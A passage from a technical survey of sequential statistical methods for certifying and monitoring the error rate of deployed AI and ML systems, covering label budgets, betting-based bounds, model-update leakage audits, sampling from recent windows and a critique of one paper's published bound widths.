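A system with a true risk of 1%, well within the limit, has only a 55% chance of producing the 59 clean labels in a row that the all-or-nothing bet needs, so this bet is less attractive than it looks in the first column. The other 45% of the time, it never certifies the system. The operator can't just start again with a fresh bet, because a second try is a second chance to be wrong and would need its own share of $\delta$. The bet tuned to 1% has a 48% chance of certifying such a system at 73 labels, a 72% chance of doing so by 113 and a 90% chance by 193. The hedged bet uses the recipe of Usama and Qadir, rescaled here to a 5% limit.

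### The general rule

These counts are special cases of one formula. If the true risk is $r$ and the bettor has guessed it correctly, the logarithm of the wealth grows by $\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)$ per label on average, where kl is the Bernoulli relative entropy defined earlier. It has to reach $\log(1/\delta)$, so the number of labels is about

$$n\approx\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)} .$$

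For a limit of 5% and a true risk of 1%,

$$\mathrm{kl}(0.01,\,0.05)=0.01\log\tfrac{0.01}{0.05}+0.99\log\tfrac{0.99}{0.95}\approx0.0247,$$

and $\log 20\approx2.996$. Dividing gives 121 labels. The same formula covers alarms, with a true risk above the limit.

| True risk | Decision, for a 5% limit and a 5% error level | Labels by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | certify | 59 |
| 1% | certify | 121 |
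| 2% | certify | 247 |
| 3% | certify | 613 |
| 4% | certify | 2,660 |
| 4.5% | certify | 11,000 |
| 6% | alarm | 3,020 |
| 7% | alarm | 796 |
| 8% | alarm | 371 |
| 10% | alarm | 145 |
| 20% | alarm | 21 |

The entries are averages, and they are slightly too low because the wealth usually overshoots 20 on the last label. The error is small for certification, where the last label is clean and raises the wealth by at most about 5%. An alarm always comes on a failure, which doubles the wealth in the bet tuned to 10%, so the final wealth is between 20 and 40 and the average number of labels is between 145 and 179.

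No test can beat the rule on average. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves this for every test that keeps its error probability at most $\delta$ and is sure to stop eventually when the hypothesis it tests is false. The proof compares a case where the risk is $r$ and the test is certain to stop with a case where the risk is exactly $\tau$ and the test may stop with probability at most $\delta$. Each label drawn in the first case gives, on average, $\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)$ of information for telling the two cases apart. An event that is certain in the first case and has probability at most $\delta$ in the second requires at least $\log(1/\delta)$ of information. The average number of labels times $\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)$ must therefore be at least $\log(1/\delta)$.

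This result doesn't depend on $\delta$ being small, but it assumes independent labels from one unchanging distribution. Agrawal and colleagues also show that the Bernoulli relative entropy remains the right quantity for 0/1 losses even if the test must be valid for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1. Graded losses with the same mean can only make the task easier. The logarithm of the betting factor is a concave function of the loss, so the same stake earns at least as much on losses spread between 0 and 1 as on losses of 0 or 1.

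The number of labels needed depends far less on the error level $\delta$ than on the distance between the risk and the limit, because $\delta$ enters only through a logarithm. Lowering $\delta$ from 5% to 1% raises the count by 54%, and lowering it from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the count by 2.3.

### Why budgets explode near the limit

When $r$ is close to $\tau$, the relative entropy is approximately

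$$\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)\approx\frac{(r-\tau)^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)},$$

so halving the gap multiplies the labels by four. The observed failure rate scatters around the true risk by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the scatter has to become smaller than the gap before anyone can tell which side of the limit the risk is on. At a gap of zero, no number of labels is enough.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same scaling for the rate at which a language model gives unacceptable answers to a prompt. Its method issues a certificate once the half-width of a confidence sequence falls below the gap $\Delta$ between the true rate and the limit, which takes on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ samples. The Hoeffding-type half-width it uses would need at least $\log(1/\delta)/(2\Delta^2)$ labels, or about 15,000, to certify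 a risk of 4% against a limit of 5%. The rule gives 2,660 because failures at a rate of 4% vary much less than in the worst case.

The table also assumes that the bettor guessed the risk correctly. An operator who doesn't know the gap in advance, and wants a test that will eventually detect any risk above the limit, however close, has to pay a little extra. Agrawal and colleagues show that for nearly all sufficiently small gaps the average count must be at least of the order

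$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)}\,\log\log\frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)} .$$

Such a test must stop within a few hundred labels for large gaps, within thousands for smaller ones, and so on. Each range uses up some of the permitted false-alarm probability, and the shares can't add up to more than $\delta$. A smaller gap means more ranges and a smaller share left for each, so the test needs stronger evidence. The effect is mild. When the gap to a 5% limit shrinks from one percentage point to a hundredth of a point, the double logarithm grows by less than half, while $1/\mathrm{kl}$ grows about ten thousandfold.

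An operator whose system has a risk of 4.5% should therefore expect to wait a long time for a verdict. The delay is a problem mainly for a gate, which stays shut in the meantime. Otherwise it matters less, because a system at 4.5% is not much better than one at 5.5%, and a wrong decision about either does little harm.

### What anytime validity costs

With a clean record, a test can allow looks at any time without needing more labels. The exact test planned for a single look and the all-or-nothing bet both need 59 labels, because both require $0.95^n\le0.05$. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies trained by reinforcement learning from a fixed number of test episodes, requires 45 clean episodes for a 5% limit at 90% confidence, the same number the all-or-nothing bet needs at $\delta=10\%$.

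Once there are failures, the bet needs more labels than an exact test. An exact test that tolerates one failure needs 93 labels, and the bet tuned to 1% needs 113. But the operator must plan for those 93 labels from the start. An operator who planned for 59 and then saw a failure cannot extend the exact test without breaking its guarantee, whereas the bet can continue with its guarantee intact. Perhaps a fairer comparison is the number of labels needed to give a system with a true risk of 1% at least a 90% chance of being certified. An exact test with 153 labels that tolerates three failures certifies such a system 93% of the time. The tuned bet needs 193 labels to reach 90%.

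Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, measured how much power is lost by making a test anytime-valid, where power is the chance of detecting a real effect within a fixed number of observations. They used 100 observations from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1 to test whether the mean was zero. The ordinary test detected the difference 91% of the time. The sequential likelihood-ratio test detected it 79% of the time when given the true mean, and 47% when it had to learn the mean from the data. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from not knowing the true value in advance, as it does for the Beta mixture.

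They then show that an operator who fixes a maximum number of observations can avoid the loss altogether. The operator plans an ordinary test for that maximum and, at every look, computes the probability that the test will reject, given the data so far and assuming that the hypothesis is true. This running probability is anytime-valid, and it agrees with the ordinary test at the end. The all-or-nothing bet is a simple case. At a risk of exactly 5%, the chance that a clean record of $n$ labels will stay clean up to 59 is $0.95^{59-n}$, which is the bettor's wealth multiplied by a constant.

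An exact test for an alarm can examine 100 labels and reject a risk of 5% if at least ten are failures. The operator can raise the alarm at the tenth failure without waiting for the remaining labels, whereas the bet in the earlier example needed twelve failures by label 100. If the operator has to stop at label 60 with eight failures, a system with a 5% risk would have had a 60% chance of producing at least two more in the remaining 40 labels. Koning and van Meer prove that the operator can use this 60% as the error level of a new test on fresh data, and that the whole procedure still has the original plan's error probability, here 2.8%. A test at the 60% level rejects very easily because the first test was already close to rejecting.

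Planning for a final sample size suits an audit before launch, which has a natural end. A monitor that runs as long as the system does has no final sample size. If the operator picks one anyway and the test ends without a rejection, the test can't detect anything after that point.

Stopping early also saves labels. By the usual normal approximation, a test with a single look needs about 220 labels for a 90% chance of detecting that a risk of 10% exceeds a limit of 5%. The tuned bet averages fewer than 180 because it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Some runs need many more labels than average, so an operator with a fixed maximum number of labels benefits less than one who can vary the number.

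### Limits of one in a thousand and below

With no failures, even the best bound needs $\log(1/\delta)/(-\log(1-\tau))$ labels, which is close to $3/\tau$ at $\delta=5\%$. A limit $\tau$ of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires 2,995 labels, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. So many labels are needed because a system that fails on average once in 1,000 outputs still has a 37% chance of producing 1,000 outputs without a failure.

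Those counts assume a system that never fails. A system whose failure rate is half the limit $\tau$ needs about $19.5/\tau$ labels, or 19,500 for a limit of 1 in 1,000. A team that collects 50 labels a day would need over a year to gather that many, compared with 60 days for a system that never fails.

Alarms need far fewer labels than certificates at such limits. If a system with a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 outputs actually fails once in 100, a well-tuned bet detects it after 213 to 377 labels on average, which is too few to certify a system that meets the limit. Each failure multiplies the wealth by ten, while a clean label changes it by less than 1%.

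*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers an extreme limit of one failure in a billion runs of a computer program. Testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. The paper adds that anytime validity raises this number by only a small factor, which is true if the bet is well chosen. The uniform Beta mixture would need about 27 billion runs, nine times as many, because it puts hardly any of its starting wealth on risks below one in a billion. At a limit of 5% the corresponding factor was 2.7, so the choice of bet matters more when the limit is stricter.

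The same paper points out that if a proof shows that a program can fail only on a small share $w$ of its inputs, the tester needs to sample only those inputs, and the required number falls by a factor of $1/w$. The same reasoning applies to other systems when harm is ruled out on the remaining inputs. Suppose the shop wants to limit very costly mistakes to 1 in 1,000 requests, and a hard-coded cap is meant to make them impossible except on the 2% of requests that involve large sums. If the cap works, the overall limit is met when at most 5% of the large requests lead to such mistakes, and 59 clean labels from that group can certify this, instead of 2,995 from all requests.

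Repeated attempts make a limit stricter. If someone can try 100 times and the chance of any success must stay below 1%, each attempt may succeed with a probability of only about 1 in 10,000. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study this for tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task made up of several milestones. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and records whether it gets past. With $k$ milestones, $B$ attempts and a permitted overall probability $\epsilon$, the number of clean results needed is roughly

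$$\log(1/\delta)\,(B/\epsilon)^{1/k}$$

if every failure sends the agent back to the start. It must then pass all the milestones in one unbroken run, and the probability of that is a product of $k$ small numbers. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the count grows in proportion to $B$ instead.

The example has four milestones, with ten clean results at each. At 97.5% confidence, these 40 results certify that the probability of passing all four is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts at single milestones if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 attempts if they erase none. By the same counting argument, testing the whole task from end to end would take about 61,000 clean runs to cover the 169 attempts. Using so few results relies on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state, which the test itself can't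 check.

### Certifying a model update

The most detailed sample counts for real models come from Usama and Qadir, whose samples need no human labels. An operator runs the old and new models on the same inputs and compares their answers to find decisions that the update changed outside its declared area. The rate of differences outside that area is the update's *leakage*. Measuring it takes computing time instead of reviewers' time, so samples of thousands of inputs are realistic.

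They bound the sample cost from both sides. The Beta mixture certifies a tolerance $\tau$ no later than the first $t$ at which the observed rate $\hat r_t$ is below $\tau$ and

$$t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r_t,\tau)>\log\frac{t+1}{\delta}.$$

In the other direction, any valid procedure that certifies an update with a true leakage of $r$ with a probability of at least $1-\beta$ needs, on average, at least

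$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\,\delta)}{\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)}$$

samples. For small $\beta$ and $\delta$ this is nearly the general rule. For an update with no leakage and a tolerance of 2%, the mixture takes 451 samples and the lower bound is 149. Their one-sided test, the hedged bet described earlier, comes within 16% of that lower bound, and their simulations of leaking updates show a similar advantage over the mixture.

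| True leakage, for a 2% tolerance | General rule | One-sided test (median) | Beta mixture (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 149 | 175 | 455 |
| 0.5% | 366 | 385 | 910 |
| 1% | 960 | 1,070 | 2,340 |
| 1.5% | 4,295 | 5,310 | 10,350 |

The data were checked after every five samples, so the numbers in the first row are slightly higher than the exact counts. The mixture's median in the last row excludes the roughly 9% of its runs that had not certified after 20,000 samples.

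Real updates were harder to certify, mostly because they changed many decisions outside their declared area. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned language models for narrow purposes, such as answering medical questions or filing science news under business. On their two main models, ordinary fine-tuning with small add-on weights changed between 8% and 33% of the decisions outside the declared area in these medical, legal and news updates. None of these updates could pass at a tolerance of 5%, however many samples were drawn. The updates that passed were trained with an extra penalty for departing from the old model's decisions on other prompts. Six of these were certified at a 5% tolerance after 200 to 1,750 samples, and one was certified at 2% after 2,325.

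They then repeated the audit on questions they had set aside, with other training methods and models of up to 72 billion parameters. They certified a leakage of at most 5% for twelve of the thirteen updates, after 350 to 1,850 samples. The thirteenth had a leakage of 4.3% and ended with an upper bound of 5.3%. They had divided the error level by four to allow for choosing among four candidate updates. At that level, by the general rule, certifying an update with 4.3% leakage takes at least 8,100 samples on average, even with a perfectly tuned bet. Their formula for the mixture gives about 27,000, more than twice the 11,951 questions in the whole set.

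More samples don't help certify a tolerance below a certain level. Rerunning the same model with a different batch size, which slightly changes the rounding, altered 0.4% to 1.2% of its multiple-choice decisions, so tolerances much below 1% could not be certified. In open-ended chat, rerunning the unchanged model altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its responses, and no update received a certificate.

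The average change can also be small when an update has completely rewritten the decisions for one group of inputs. One update that inserted new facts changed only 5.3% of the decisions outside its area, but 89% of those on closely related questions. Certifying each group separately prevents this but takes more samples. Ten groups that share an error level of 5% need 104 clean samples each at a tolerance of 5%, or 1,040 in total, compared with 59 for the average.

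The leakage bounds for successive updates add up. Four updates with a certified leakage of 5% each guarantee only that at most 20% of decisions outside all the declared areas have changed, and after 20 such updates the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Comparing the latest model directly with the original gives a tighter bound. In one sequence of four updates to one model, the certified leakage was 5.2% by direct comparison and 12.0% by adding the bounds for each update.

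Low leakage can let human labels for the old model help certify the new one, although it doesn't show that either model is right. If reviewers have certified that the old model's risk is at most 5%, and a comparison over all inputs certifies that the new model decides differently on at most 2%, the new model's risk is at most 7%. The two certificates have to split the error level between them, and both must describe the same kind of traffic.

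### Checking a budget before labelling

An operator can often tell that the planned number of labels is too small before labelling anything. The first check needs only the limit $\tau$ and the error level $\delta$. If $(1-\tau)^n>\delta$, then $n$ labels can't certify the system even if all are clean, because a system just over the limit would also produce $n$ clean labels with probability above $\delta$. For the shop, whose limit is 10%, the minimum is 29 labels, so one day's 50 labels could in principle be enough.

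The second check needs a guess at the true risk, for example from tests before launch. Usama and Qadir's lower bound then gives the smallest number of labels that could be enough to certify the system with a chosen probability. For a 90% chance of certifying its model, the shop needs at least 233 labels (five days of reviewing) if the true risk is 6%, and at least 4,148 (83 days) if it is 9%. The calculation takes a minute and may show that a gate would stay shut for a whole season.

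A budget that passes this check may still be too small. For a true risk of 1% and a limit of 5%, the lower bound for a 90% chance of certifying is 97 labels, but the bet tuned to 1% needs 193. The operator can find the second number by simulating labels at the assumed risk and counting how often the chosen bound certifies within the budget. The simulation is worth repeating for several risks, since the assumed risk is the weakest part of the calculation.

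Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, applies the same kind of check to choosing the best of several classifiers on a fixed set of examples, when each classifier may decline the cases it is least confident about. The predictions and confidence rankings are known before labelling, and they determine how much any one label could change the comparison. Adding up the largest possible changes gives a lower bound on the number of labels needed. In 96 of 108 comparisons, this bound showed before any labelling that a budget of 20% of the labels would be too small.

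Kuboyama's answers are certain, so they require many labels. In tests with pretrained image classifiers, settling the choice exactly took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Certainty about risk would require an even larger share. To be sure that at most 100 of a day's 1,000 refund decisions were wrong, the shop would have to check at least 900 of them. Accepting a small probability of error reduces the count to dozens or hundreds.

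If there is no earlier estimate of the risk, a small pilot can provide one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses a pilot to size an audit of whether an online service runs the language model it advertises. The audit system, IRIS, first queries known models a few times, estimates how fast the error falls with each query, and takes the pessimistic end of that estimate. It uses that value to set the number of queries before contacting the suspect service. With the same total budget, this method met the target accuracy for 87% of the model pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number of queries.

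The shop could use its first day's labels similarly, but 3 failures in 50 are compatible with a true risk from about 1% to 16%, and the number of labels needed varies greatly over that range. A pilot of this size can rule out some plans but can't confirm one. A bettor may still use the pilot labels to choose the stakes on later ones.

When a budget fails these checks, relaxing the error level from 5% to 10% helps little, because it reduces the number of labels needed by only 23%. Raising the risk limit helps much more if the system's true risk is close to it. For a true risk of 4%, raising the limit from 5% to 6% cuts the number of labels needed from 2,660 to 750. The operator has to choose the limit before seeing the labels and be willing to accept a risk of 6%.

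## Bounding the risk of a recent window from a random sample

Labels that certify a constant risk prove little once the risk drifts. An operator who expects drift can instead bound the *window risk*, which is the mean loss of the most recent $N$ outputs:

$$R_t=\frac1N\sum_{i=t-N+1}^{t}\ell_i .$$

The risk of a recent window is a compromise between the running risk since deployment and the risk at the present moment. The running risk reacts too slowly to a sudden change. The risk at the present moment would be the most useful number, and *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) sets out to monitor it, but a stream that delivers one output at a time offers at most one label per moment, which is too few for a useful bound. A recent window stays close to the present and still contains enough outputs to sample.

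The window risk also differs slightly from the model's underlying error probability, because it averages losses that have already occurred. A model with a steady error probability of 5% typically makes between 43 and 57 errors in a window of 1,000 decisions. If it makes 57, the window risk is 5.7%, and reviewers could determine that exactly by checking all 1,000 decisions.

### Why drift does not affect the bound

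Suppose the shop's window is one day's 1,000 decisions, and the operator draws 50 of them at random for review. Each decision is right or wrong before anyone checks it. All have the same chance of entering the sample, so the expected loss of a drawn decision is the average of the 1,000 losses, which is $R_t$. This holds whether the errors are spread evenly over the day or all came after a faulty update at 5 p.m.

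The only randomness in this argument comes from the operator's draw. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives its bounds from this randomness alone, treating the $N$ values as fixed numbers and assuming nothing about how they arose. Drift changes the losses in the window but does not affect the draw.

The draw must not depend on the unseen losses, as it would if reviewers were more likely to pick cases with complaints. The outputs should also exist before the draw, or at least the system's behavior must not depend on which outputs reviewers will check.

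The risk of one window is a fixed number, even under drift, so the operator may intersect all the intervals computed as that window's labels come in. The next window needs a new set of intervals.

### Sampling without replacement

An operator never needs to check the same output twice, which saves labels when the window is small. Take a window of 100 outputs and a limit of 5%. To certify it, the operator has to rule out six or more failures. If there were exactly six, the probability that $n$ randomly drawn outputs are all clean would be

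$$p_n=\frac{94}{100}\cdot\frac{93}{99}\cdots\frac{95-n}{101-n}.$$

This falls below 5% at $n=39$, so 39 clean labels are enough in an audit of fixed size, compared with 59 for an unlimited stream. Each clean label leaves fewer unchecked outputs, so the six supposed failures would make up a larger share of them. After 38 clean labels, that share would be 6 of the remaining 62, or almost 10%, so the last clean label is stronger evidence than the first.

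This effect accounts for only half of the saving of 20 labels. The other ten are saved because the risk of a window of 100 changes in steps of one percentage point, so the lowest possible value above the 5% limit is 6%. In an unlimited stream, ruling out 6% takes 49 clean labels, ten fewer than ruling out 5%.

A bettor who stakes everything on a window without failures also reaches a wealth of 20 at the 39th clean label, and may check the wealth after every label. As in a stream, a single failure reduces that wealth to zero. To hedge against this, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas spread the starting wealth over all possible numbers of failures, in proportions they call a working prior. With equal proportions, the wealth against six failures after $n$ clean labels is $1/((n+1)\,p_n)$, which passes 20 at $n=69$. The matching Beta mixture for an unlimited stream needs 158 clean labels.

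The operator can base the working prior on earlier windows. An accurate prior narrows the interval. The interval stays valid even if the prior is badly wrong, though it will be wider. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) gives a construction that is always tighter than the working-prior method.

For graded losses, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapt their betting intervals in a similar way. If the window's mean loss were $m$, the outputs still unchecked before the $i$-th draw would have the mean

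$$m_i=\frac{Nm-\sum_{j<i}X_j}{N-i+1},$$

where $X_j$ is the loss of the $j$-th drawn output. The bettor therefore bets against $m_i$ instead of $m$.

The saving shrinks as the window grows. With a limit of 5%, a window of 1,024 outputs needs 56 clean labels, only three fewer than an unlimited stream. For a Hoeffding-type interval, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas find that the gain is negligible when the number of labels is about $\sqrt N$ or less, and substantial when the labels cover a sizable share of the window. By their formula, 64 labels from a window of 1,024 make the interval about 3% narrower.

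Shekhar and Ramdas (2026), in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*, study how narrow such intervals can get at very small error levels. Their answer depends on a quantity that takes over the role of relative entropy. For 0/1 losses, with a failure rate of $p$ in the sample and $q$ in the window, and with $\beta=n/N$ the share of outputs checked, it is

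$$I=\mathrm{kl}(p,q)+\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,\mathrm{kl}\!\left(\frac{q-\beta p}{1-\beta},\,q\right).$$

The first term is the information each label would provide in an unlimited stream. The second is the extra information from sampling without replacement, which grows with the share of outputs checked.

### The certificate of Lamaakal and colleagues

Lamaakal and colleagues use random samples from a moving window as the safety check in their controller. Their window has 1,024 outputs, and labels arrive 50 outputs late. After each output, the controller goes through these steps:

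1. It takes the 1,024 outputs that end 50 outputs before the present, so that their labels can have arrived.
2. It sets the size of the audit. This is 64 labels if the bound is above the limit, 32 if the bound is at most 2 percentage points below it or the monitoring signals look unusual, and 8 otherwise.
3. It draws that many outputs uniformly from the window and requests labels for those that don't have one yet.
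4. It computes the mean loss $\hat R_t$ of the drawn outputs.
5. It adds a radius to get the upper bound $U_t$, and compares this with the limit.

With $n$ labels in the audit, the bound is

$$U_t=\hat R_t+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6\,\delta_t}},\qquad \delta_t=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

This is the one-sided Hoeffding bound with the union bound applied twice. The first split gives the window at time $t$ the share $\delta_t$. The second divides $\delta_t$ among all possible sample sizes, which adds the factor $\pi^2n^2/6$ and lets the operator stop an audit at any label. Writing out both splits gives

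$$U_t=\hat R_t+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)+2\log(nt)+2\log(\pi^2/6)}{2n}} .$$

The proof is sound, and it needs no assumption about drift. The difficulty is the width of the bound.

### Checking the label sizes

The main experiments of Lamaakal and colleagues use a limit of $\tau=0.20$ and an error level of $\delta=0.05$. If an audit finds no failures, $\hat R_t$ is zero and the bound equals the radius. The published formulas then give these values:

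| Clean labels in the audit | Bound at $t=1$ | Bound at $t=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Even the largest audit can't bring the bound down to 0.20, so the gate would stay shut even for a model that never makes a mistake. The right-hand column is closer to practice, because the first full window is available only after 1,074 outputs. A clean audit of eight labels then gives an uninformative bound above 1.

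The formula requires 180 labels at $t=1$ and 371 at $t=1{,}000$ to reach 0.20 with no failures. Lamaakal and colleagues also give a correction for sampling without replacement, which lowers these numbers to 150 and 268. They nevertheless report experiments in which the controller mostly leaves a safe system alone, so they presumably used a tighter bound or more labels per bound than in the published settings.

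Pooling the labels from successive audits could close the gap, but the paper doesn't describe doing this. Step 3 avoids labelling the same output twice, but the bound uses only the latest draw. As written, the algorithm draws 64 outputs after each new output while the gate is shut. After 50 such draws, it would hold labels for about 95% of the window. An operator could then count the unlabelled 5% as failures and get an upper bound with no probability of error.

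A tighter bound would also help. The next table shows how many clean labels are needed to certify a window risk of at most 0.20, with the same share $\delta_t$ for each window.

| Bound | At $t=1$ | At $t=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Published radius | 180 | 371 |
| Published radius, corrected for no replacement | 150 | 268 |
| Hoeffding, audit size fixed before the draw | 44 | 217 |
| Exact bound for 0/1 losses | 16 | 78 |
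| Exact bound, without replacement | 16 | 75 |

The third row drops the split over sample sizes, which the published algorithm doesn't need because the controller sets the size of each audit before drawing the sample. Most of the remaining difference arises because the exact bounds avoid Hoeffding's worst-case variance.

A better formula alone would not make audits of 64 labels large enough. Even the exact bound needs more than 64 labels at $t=1{,}000$, and a real model has some failures, which raise the number. If 10% of the outputs in the window are bad, the general rule $\log(1/\delta_t)/\mathrm{kl}(0.10,0.20)$ gives about 470 labels. That is nearly half the window, so sampling without replacement now matters, and using $I$ in place of kl lowers the number to about 340.

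### Splitting the error level over successive windows

Much of this looseness comes from issuing a new certificate after every output. Two successive windows share 1,023 of their 1,024 outputs, but the union bound does not take this overlap into account. By $t=1{,}000$, the share $\delta_t$ has shrunk to about 3 in 100 million.

The operator can audit less often and still have a bound at every moment. When the window moves by one output, one loss enters and one leaves, so the window risk can rise by at most $1/N$ per output, or 4.9 percentage points over 50 outputs. A bound of 0.15 therefore guarantees a window risk below 0.20 for the next 50 outputs, with no new labels and no further chance of error. If the operator audits every 50 outputs and splits $\delta$ over audits instead of outputs, the audit at $t=1{,}000$ is only the twentieth. With the exact bound, it needs 59 clean labels, within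 the limit of 64.

This works until the 31st audit. After that, each audit's share of $\delta$ is too small for 64 clean labels to be enough. An operator who knows how many audits to expect can divide $\delta$ equally among them, which makes the first audits harder to pass and the last ones easier. With 1,000 equal shares and a target of 0.20, each audit needs 45 clean labels.

No way of splitting $\delta$ lets audits of a fixed size keep certifying windows forever. If one output in five is bad, 64 random labels are all clean about once in 1.6 million audits, and this is certain to happen over an unlimited number of separate windows. A rule that certifies any window with 64 clean labels, however late the window comes, will therefore eventually certify a bad one.

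*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) reaches a similar limit with a different method. Fang controls how often prediction intervals miss the true value in streams where the true value always becomes known. To bound a window, Fang subtracts the running total at its start from the running total at its end, and both totals have a margin of error. These margins grow with time while a fixed window does not, so the guarantee is informative only over a finite monitoring period. Fang recommends windows that grow faster than the square root of the elapsed time, such as the latest half of the history, although after two years that window covers a full year.

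For the shop, a yearly guarantee is simpler to state, and it means accepting a new 5% chance of error each year. Split evenly across weekly audits, that allows each audit about a 0.096% chance of error. Suppose reviewers find 14 failures among the 350 labels from a week's 7,000 decisions. If more than 10% of the decisions had been wrong, a sample would contain 14 or fewer failures at most 0.0024% of the time. This is below 0.096%, so the certificate would pass with this result in any week of the year.

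The 350 labels can come from seven daily reviews. Shekhar and Ramdas use an old result that if items are selected independently with the same probability, then, given the number selected, they are a uniform random sample without replacement. The shop could therefore select each request for review with a probability of 5% as it arrives, and later treat the labels in any given window as a random sample from that window.

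This kind of pooling requires that early labels don't affect later outputs in the same window. If a bad result on Tuesday leads the operator to roll the model back, Wednesday's losses depend on which requests reviewers checked on Tuesday. Drawing a new random sample after the window closes avoids this problem, and any outputs in it that reviewers have already labelled don't need to be labelled again.

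### Window length and label delay

A longer window contains more labels but reacts more slowly. The shop labels one request in twenty, and its labels arrive two days late. The table assumes that reviewers find failures in 4% of the labelled requests and that the operator computes a single exact 95% upper bound. The faulty update raised the error rate from 4% to 20%. The last column shows how many requests the system handles after that update before the risk of the latest fully labelled window reaches 10%.

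| Window | Labels | Upper bound | Requests until the window risk reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one day) | 50 | 12.1% | 2,375 |
| 7,000 (one week) | 350 | 6.2% | 4,625 |
| 30,000 (one month) | 1,500 | 4.9% | 13,250 |

The one-week window can certify a model that is well within the limit, which the one-day window can't, and it still reacts within five days. The monthly window tightens the bound by little more than one percentage point and takes more than a week longer to react.

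The label delay accounts for 2,000 requests in every row. More labels don't shorten it, and it matters most for short windows. In the experiments of Lamaakal and colleagues, where the delay is short compared with the window, recovery time after drift increased from 54 to 78 outputs when the delay was raised from 0 to 100 outputs.

A delay in labeling doesn't invalidate the bound as long as the choice of outputs doesn't depend on their labels. But the operator shouldn't compute the bound from only the labels that have arrived, because difficult cases may take longer to judge and fail more often. It is safer to wait for all the sample's labels or count every missing label as a failure.

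Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, analyze the choice of window length for estimating the current risk. Suppose that each period brings one label and that the risk moves by at most $\Delta$ from one period to the next. An average over the last $k$ periods then has an error of roughly

$$k\Delta+\frac{1}{\sqrt k},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The first term is the bias from old data and the second is sampling error. The best window length is proportional to $\Delta^{-2/3}$, and the error it leaves is proportional to $\Delta^{1/3}$. If the drift becomes eight times faster, the best window is four times shorter and the error doubles.

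Operators rarely know $\Delta$, so Han and colleagues choose the window from the data. Their method compares each candidate window's average with those of the shorter windows inside it. A difference too large to be explained by sampling error suggests that the longer window contains outdated data. The method then picks the window that minimizes the sum of estimated bias and sampling error, and the resulting error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelets to separate the trend from the noise, and achieves optimal error rates without an explicit window.

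These methods help an operator choose $N$, but they don't provide a certificate, because their error bounds depend on the drift, which is unknown. An operator who chooses the window after seeing its labels also has to split the error level over all the lengths considered. Otherwise the operator will tend to pick a window that looks good by luck. Lamaakal and colleagues keep $N$ fixed and leave adaptive windows to future work.

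### Separate bounds for subgroups

Like the average leakage of a model update, the window risk can be low even when one group is badly affected. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests come from abroad and the model gets every one of them wrong, those errors add only 5 percentage points to the window risk.

A simple random sample of 50 requests contains two or three foreign ones on average, too few for a separate bound. The operator can instead draw a random sample within each group, which Lamaakal and colleagues allow for in their guarantee. If each group gets half of the 5% error level, certifying a limit of 10% in each takes 22 clean labels from the 50 foreign requests and 34 from the 950 domestic ones. The total of 56 is more than a day's budget and twice the 28 needed to certify the window as a whole.

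Reviewers must label a larger share of the requests in a small group, because the number of labels needed depends mainly on the limit and hardly on the size of the group. Sampling without replacement reduces this number somewhat, but reviewers would still have to check almost half of the foreign requests. A longer window for the small group would spread this work over more days, but it would also slow the reaction.

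When the groups have different sampling rates, the plain average of all labels no longer estimates the window risk. In this example, 39% of the labels come from 5% of the requests. To get an upper bound for the whole window, the operator averages the groups' upper bounds, weighting each by the group's share of the requests, here 5% and 95%.

### From past outputs to the next one

Even a perfect bound on the window risk describes only outputs that already exist. Fang proves that no method can guarantee a low risk for every future output if the data may change arbitrarily. The proof compares two worlds that are identical up to now. Nothing changes in the first, while in the second the next true value falls far outside whatever interval the method has just issued. The method receives the same data in both worlds, so it issues the same interval, which almost certainly misses the true value in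 the second. It can avoid this only by issuing an interval that covers every possible value, which amounts to abstaining.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a related result for language models that receive feedback only on the outputs they emit. If the data may shift arbitrarily, any procedure that keeps emitting outputs will exceed its risk limit under some shift.

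A forecast therefore needs an assumption about the speed of the drift. Suppose the shop's one-week window ended two days ago and has a bound of 6.2%. Its outputs are 5.5 days old on average. If the model's error probability never rises by more than half a percentage point a day, it is now at most 2.75 points above its average for that window. The current error probability is then at most about 9%, plus a small allowance for chance variation in the window.

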